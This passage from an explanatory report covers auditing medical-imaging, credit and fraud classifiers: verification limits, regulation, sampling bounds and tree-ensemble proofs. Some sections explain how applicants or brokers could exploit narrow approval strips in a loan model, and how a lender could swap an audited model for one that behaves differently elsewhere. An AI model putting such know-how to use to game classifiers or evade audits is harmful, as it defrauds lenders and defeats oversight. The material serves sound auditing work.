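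A software update raises the same problem as a new hospital. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara, the product used in MASAI, on Norwegian mammograms. The older version, 1.7, gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and the newer one, 2.1, to 93.5%. For interval cancers the shares were 45.0% and 44.5%, so only the cancers that radiologists were already finding showed an improvement. MASAI used version 1.7, so its results don't automatically apply to later versions. Judging by data from outside the trial, the newer version is probably at least as good.

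### Proofs about medical images

Formal verification could address the question about single images that the trial leaves open. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a verifier for changes to a limited number of pixels and names medical imaging as a possible use. If verification succeeds for an image, no change to up to k of its pixels can alter the classifier's answer. A scan of 64 by 64 pixels has 11 billion possible choices of pixels when k = 3, but the verifier doesn't have to try them all if it has a linear lower bound on the score. It calculates how far each pixel could lower the bound on its own, and the k largest reductions together give the bound's minimum.

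Proving this property makes sense if the concern is faulty detector pixels or dust. But some early cancers show up on a mammogram only as a cluster of tiny calcium specks, each perhaps a few pixels wide. Requiring that no small change alter the answer could therefore be wrong, and the auditor needs a radiologist to say which small changes are harmless.

Reducing the image size makes this worse. Suppose a developer shrinks a mammogram from 4,096 by 4,096 pixels to 64 by 64 by averaging blocks of pixels. A bright speck of five by five pixels raises the average of its block by at most 25/4,096, or about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a verifier proves that the answer stays "clear" when every pixel of the small image changes by up to 0.01, it has also proved that adding such a speck to any number of blocks doesn't change the answer. The proof would be valid, and it would show that the classifier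 can't detect this sign of cancer on that image.

Verifying the full image avoids this but is much harder. A mammogram can have more than ten million pixels, over sixty times as many values as the largest images in the 2026 verification competition. Randomised smoothing works at any image size, but it certifies only tiny changes to each pixel. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies that all agree, the certified radius is 0.95, which covers a change of only 0.0003 in each of ten million pixels. It doesn't cover a single pixel turning from black to white, a distance of 1. Noise this strong would also hide the calcium specks, so the smoothed classifier might well be stable only because it could no longer detect them.

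Some research addresses the verification of medical classifiers. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites work on parallel verification for medical imaging. Its title suggests that how much robustness a verifier can certify depends heavily on the random seed used in training. A vendor who retrains a classifier on new scans would therefore need new proofs, even if the design and accuracy stay the same.

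### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its main document on this subject is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025. The draft's 67 pages of recommendations cover a product's whole life, according to Al-Faruque (2025) in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*. The FDA put the final version on its second-priority list in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made it a top priority for the next twelve months, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

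*AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says that under the guidance, developers should validate performance across representative populations, deal with bias early and monitor devices in use for drift. Developers would need evidence about error rates to do this, including error rates in subgroups and at new hospitals. The summary mentions no requirement to make a claim about the decision boundary.

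*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the FDA's final guidance on updates. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device, then make the changes it covers without a new application each time. An auditor should still ask for new test results after each change. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images rather than choosing from fixed classes.

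According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, medical devices with AI can fall under the "high-risk" rules of the European Union's AI Act as well as the medical-device regulations. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout their life. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, both internal ones and those in its surroundings.

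Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy or sample size and doesn't require a confidence interval. A provider could apparently declare a sensitivity of 80% whether it tested the classifier on 20 cancers or 2,000. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually fill this gap.

The Act's cybersecurity rules are its most relevant to the decision boundary. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A proof of local robustness could help show that a provider has done this, but so could controls on who can submit images to the system. Article 15 doesn't mention the boundary or require a certified distance from it.

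These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set the starting date for AI in regulated products at 2 August 2028. Devices already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit requirements, including those in Article 15, where the product's own regulations protect people at least as well, and gives it until August 2027 to specify where this applies.

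The requirements may change again before they take effect. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the medical-device regulations and revise the AI Act's list of product laws. The TÜV association, which represents German testing organisations, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the proposal would take medical devices out of the Act. The July amendment has already moved machinery to a part of the list where Article 15 doesn't apply directly, though the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. The European Parliament will vote on the medical-device reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

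## Credit and fraud classifiers: inputs chosen by interested people

Loan applicants fill in their own forms, and fraudsters choose the amount, the time and the shop, whereas patients can't choose how a tumour looks on a scan. Applicants and fraudsters both gain if the classifier makes a mistake in their favour. A test-set certificate covers inputs from the distribution D, which they can change once they learn how the classifier behaves.

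### A thin strip of approvals

Suppose a loan classifier with twenty input fields makes sensible decisions, except that it approves almost anyone who gives dental treatment as the purpose of the loan and asks to repay over exactly 37 months. A thin extension of its approval region then runs through the part of the input space where it should refuse. If one applicant in 100 names dental treatment and, independently, one in 1,000 asks for 37 months, one application in 100,000 falls in the extension.

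As with the scanner that produced one test scan in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 applications will probably contain none of these. If the classifier makes no other errors, the auditor will then correctly certify an error rate of at most 0.03%. A bank with 100,000 applications a year would approve about one person a year by this route. But every refused applicant could gain approval by making two free changes that don't affect whether they can repay. If a broker notices the pattern and submits applications with both changes for 1,000 clients who should be refused, the error rate rises to about 1%, more than thirty times the certified bound.

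Random noise reaches a flat boundary fairly easily in twenty dimensions, but it would rarely produce both of these values at once. A test of the boundary's total area could also miss the strip, because removing the strip changes few of the classifier's answers.

A systematic search does much better. If each of the twenty fields has 100 possible values, changing any two gives 1.9 million variants of an application, and an auditor with query access can try them. For a small colour image, changing any two of the 3,072 values gives about 300 billion variants. Not every changed decision is a fault, since an applicant who pays off a debt is a better risk. The auditor should concentrate on fields that applicants can change without becoming more likely to repay.

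Narrow strips like this occur in trained models. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, define a glitch as three nearby inputs that differ in one field, where the model classifies the middle one differently from the two on either side. In their example, a dental loan is refused at 36 months, approved at 37 and refused at 38. They found glitches in almost every published model they examined.

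### Few defaults, and none among the refused

Even without strategic applicants, lenders have little data on their mistakes. If 1% of approved borrowers default, 10,000 loans produce only about 100 defaults. At the same rate, a group that receives 5% of the loans has about five defaults, and the 95% confidence interval for its default rate runs from 0.3% to 2.3%. A bank that counts defaults within two years of approval also has to judge today's classifier on people who applied at least two years ago.

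The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The hospital has the same problem when it follows up only flagged scans, and the remedy is similar. The bank has to approve a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If about 20% of them would default, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 loans. About 50 of those loans would default, so at a loss of £5,000 per default, the labels would cost about £250,000.

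Delayed labels cause a more basic difficulty. Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that old labels and current scores can't bound the current error rate unless the auditor assumes a limit on how fast that rate can change. No labels have arrived yet for the transactions that a classifier approves automatically today, so everything the auditor has seen is consistent with all of them being honest and with all of them being fraudulent.

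### When can a fraud team let the classifier decide?

Deng studies a system that approves transactions with low fraud scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to an analyst. Analysts also check a random sample of the transactions that the system would decide alone. The system may approve automatically below a given score only if

$$U+L\times\text{age}\le\alpha$$

Here U is an upper confidence bound on the fraud rate in the checked transactions, "age" is the average age of that evidence, L is the fastest rise in risk that the organisation allows for, and α is the highest acceptable fraud rate.

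If the checks find no fraud, the number needed at 95% confidence is

$$m=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln\big(1-(\alpha-L\times\text{age})\big)}$$

With α = 2%, the required number of checks is 149 if risk can't rise and 299 if the allowance for drift is half the limit. Once the allowance reaches 2%, no number of checks is enough. Deng also divides the 5% chance of error among up to 40 thresholds for each action and all future periods, which raises the requirement from 149 checks to 390 in the first period and 857 in the 112th.

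Deng tested the procedure on three sets of past transactions and on BAF, a set of synthetic bank-account applications. For each set, Deng trained a model of 50 decision trees on the earliest part of the data and used the latest part for the test. The fraud labels came with the data, but Deng simulated the delays and the random checks. In the table, drift is the allowed rise in risk per period, as a share of α. A period is a day for online payments, an hour for card payments, a time step for bitcoin and a month for BAF.

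| Data | Fraud rate in test data | Limit α for approvals | Share checked | Automated, no drift | Total human review | Automated, 2.5% drift | Automated, 10% drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 3.7% | 2% | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Card payments | 0.15% | 0.1% | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 6.3% | 2% | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 59.5% | 0% |
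| BAF | 1.3% | 2% | 10% | 99.3% | about 11% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Automation and review add up to more than 100% because analysts check some of the automated decisions. More checking doesn't always save work. In a related comparison on the online payments, analysts reviewed 27.0% of transactions when the system checked 5% at random, 23.2% at 10%, and 37.6% at 30%. The system can't justify automation with too few checks, but too many take up the analysts' time.

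The margin for online payments was narrow on one recorded day. The 6,643 checks used as evidence were 15 days old on average and included 85 frauds. They gave an upper bound of 1.906%, against a limit of 2%. If the organisation had allowed for a rise of more than 0.006 percentage points a day, it would have needed a lower threshold. The system automatically approved 2,777 payments that day, of which 41 (1.48%) were fraudulent.

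The BAF experiment failed the main test Deng had set in advance. Automation was supposed to stop completely at 10% drift in every run, but it stayed at 99.2%. The bound didn't fail. The BAF evidence was only one month old, so an allowance of 10% per month used a tenth of the limit, whereas 10% per day over 15 days would use one and a half times the limit. Deng concludes that organisations can't all use the same drift figure to decide when to stop automating. The BAF task was also too easy. Only 1.3% of applications were fraudulent, so the bank could have approved every application and stayed under the 2% limit.

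The method's weak point is L, the organisation's allowance for drift. In a simulation where the organisation allowed for only half the true drift, the procedure wrongly authorised automation up to 61% of the time, compared with 4% when the allowance was correct. Deng found the past data too sparse to set L. The fraudsters in these datasets also could not react to Deng's thresholds, but in deployment they would look for whatever the system approves.

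Continuous random checks have an advantage over a one-off test set because a weak spot becomes easier to detect as more people exploit it. If fraudsters used one for 1% of the 2,777 automatic approvals, they would commit about 28 frauds a day. The system checked 308 automated payments that day, and at that rate analysts would find about three of the 28 daily. The bank would still lose money until the results came in, particularly if the frauds were large. Among approved card payments, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the transactions.

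### Approval rates by group

Fairness audits of lending often measure the gap between two groups' approval rates. The auditor needs only the classifier's answers for this, not repayment records, so delays and missing labels don't matter. With m random applications from each group, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that the measured gap is wrong by ε or more at no more than

$$2e^{-m\varepsilon^2}$$

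Regardless of the number of fields, measuring the gap to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 1,476 applications from each group, and measuring it to within 1 point takes 36,889.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, ask whether an auditor who chooses the queries can do better than random sampling. Their lower bound depends on the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the possible classifiers can label in every combination. If d is at least 1,600 and the allowed error ε is at most 2.5 percentage points, any method needs on the order of min(d, 1/ε²) queries. With fewer, it will be wrong by more than ε with probability above 1/8 for some classifier and population. Random sampling is therefore close to the best possible method for very flexible classifiers.

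If the auditor knows that the score is linear and knows the normal distribution that each group's applications follow, they can locate the boundary with a binary search along each field. By the formula in Yan and Zhang's analysis, a classifier with twenty fields needs roughly 1,200 queries for a precision of 1 point, compared with about 74,000 random applications.

These results describe the classifier that the auditor queried. The lender might later replace it with one that gives the same answers on the audited applications and different answers elsewhere. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, calculate how far the gap between the two groups could then move if the lender's type of model can fit any set of answers. The width of the range of possible gaps equals the unaudited share of one group plus the unaudited share of the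 other. After an audit of 10% of each group, the width is 1.8 out of a maximum of 2 whichever applications the auditor chose, so no choice of queries beats random sampling in this situation. In their experiments on tabular data, flexible models such as boosted trees generally left more room for such changes than linear ones.

Random sampling is still useful, because an auditor can draw fresh applications after every update, or sample decisions from the live system, with the same effort as before. The difficulty is making sure the audited model is the one in use, and Godinot and colleagues argue that regulators need more than query access.

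Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, consider lenders who announce which type of model they will switch to. Their auditor estimates the current gap and finds a model of the new type with the same gap. They give a sample size of order s/ε², where s measures how many different patterns of treatment the new type can produce across the two groups. They also prove that no sample is large enough if the new type has infinite VC dimension.

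However, the definition of s needs correcting, because it relies on a claim that any largest set of inputs the models can label in every combination must include both groups. Yan and Zhang give an example where every such set lies in one group. The experiments are also small. With 1,000 examples, the estimated gap was wrong by 2.3 points on one dataset and 0.8 on the other, although the text reports errors below 0.5.

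### Proofs for trees and monotone scores

Lenders often use models for which an auditor with white-box access can prove global properties. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as "is income below £30,000?", and outputs a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. The thresholds in these tests divide the input space into a finite set of boxes, and every application in a box gets the same score. Two fields with two thresholds each make nine boxes. Twenty fields with ten thresholds each make about 7 × 10²⁰, too many to list, but a solver can rule out large groups of boxes at once.

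*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) reports that random forests, which average their trees, passed a check on the range of their outputs within fractions of a second. It also reports that boosted trees, each trained to correct the earlier ones, caused a combinatorial explosion. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents a method that gives valid upper and lower bounds even if the auditor stops it early, which makes it more useful in slow cases.

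Chandra and colleagues prove that finding glitches is NP-complete even for trees four questions deep. In practice, their tool could usually search ensembles with hundreds of input fields and up to 1,000 trees, each up to eight questions deep, in about an hour and a half. A search that finishes without finding a glitch rules out glitches across all possible applications, including ones no honest applicant would submit.

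The loan example also violates insensitivity, which requires that changing only certain fields never changes the output by more than a set amount. The auditor can choose loan purpose and repayment period as those fields, or age and sex for a fairness audit. Earlier tools looked for a single pair of inputs that violates the property. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) estimate how many boxes contain violations, with a guaranteed limit on the error at a stated confidence. They tested the method on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees, each three to six questions deep, and found it about ten times faster than the alternatives. The count gives every box equal weight, even those without any real applicants, so it measures how many boxes someone who can choose their inputs could exploit, not how many people the classifier treats unfairly.

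Monotonicity is often easier to prove. If no tree in an ensemble lowers its output when income rises, the sum of their outputs doesn't fall either. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses this fact on a 100-tree model of ground movement in earthquakes. Checking the whole model took 480 seconds, while checking the trees separately took less than a second each. The shortcut can fail to prove that a monotonic model is monotonic, because one tree may offset another's violation.

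If a credit score is monotone in a field, improving that field never lowers the score. If it is monotone in every field, a classifier that refuses one applicant must also refuse everyone who is no better in any field. But with twenty fields, refusing an applicant at the midpoint of every field's range determines the decision for only about a millionth of the input space.

Monotonicity guarantees that overstating income never lowers an applicant's score, so it doesn't prevent lying, and the bank still has to check payslips. It also doesn't apply to fields with no natural order, such as the purpose of the loan.

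### What bank supervisors ask for

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaces the 2011 guidance on banks' models. It recommends that banks validate a model before first use, compare its outputs with what happened, and monitor it as customers and markets change. The same principles apply to models from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

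The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and isn't enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance sets no minimum sample size or confidence level and doesn't require proofs about the decision boundary.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was one of the other two agencies. Its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws the OCC's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring, and repeats a 2025 clarification that community banks don't have to validate their models every year.

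In November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence*, a framework for examiners that uses the title's term for what the agency previously called artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions and fraud detection, but it is meant more for generative AI and for agents that act on their own (OCC, 2026). The April guidance excludes both of these and still applies to ordinary models, such as tree-based credit scores.

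The EU AI Act's accuracy and robustness rules for high-risk systems cover credit scoring of individuals, but not fraud detection. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating on the basis of race, sex and other grounds, and entitles refused applicants to the reasons for the decision. A lender who gives honest reasons also tells the applicant which fields to change, so an auditor should test those fields first.
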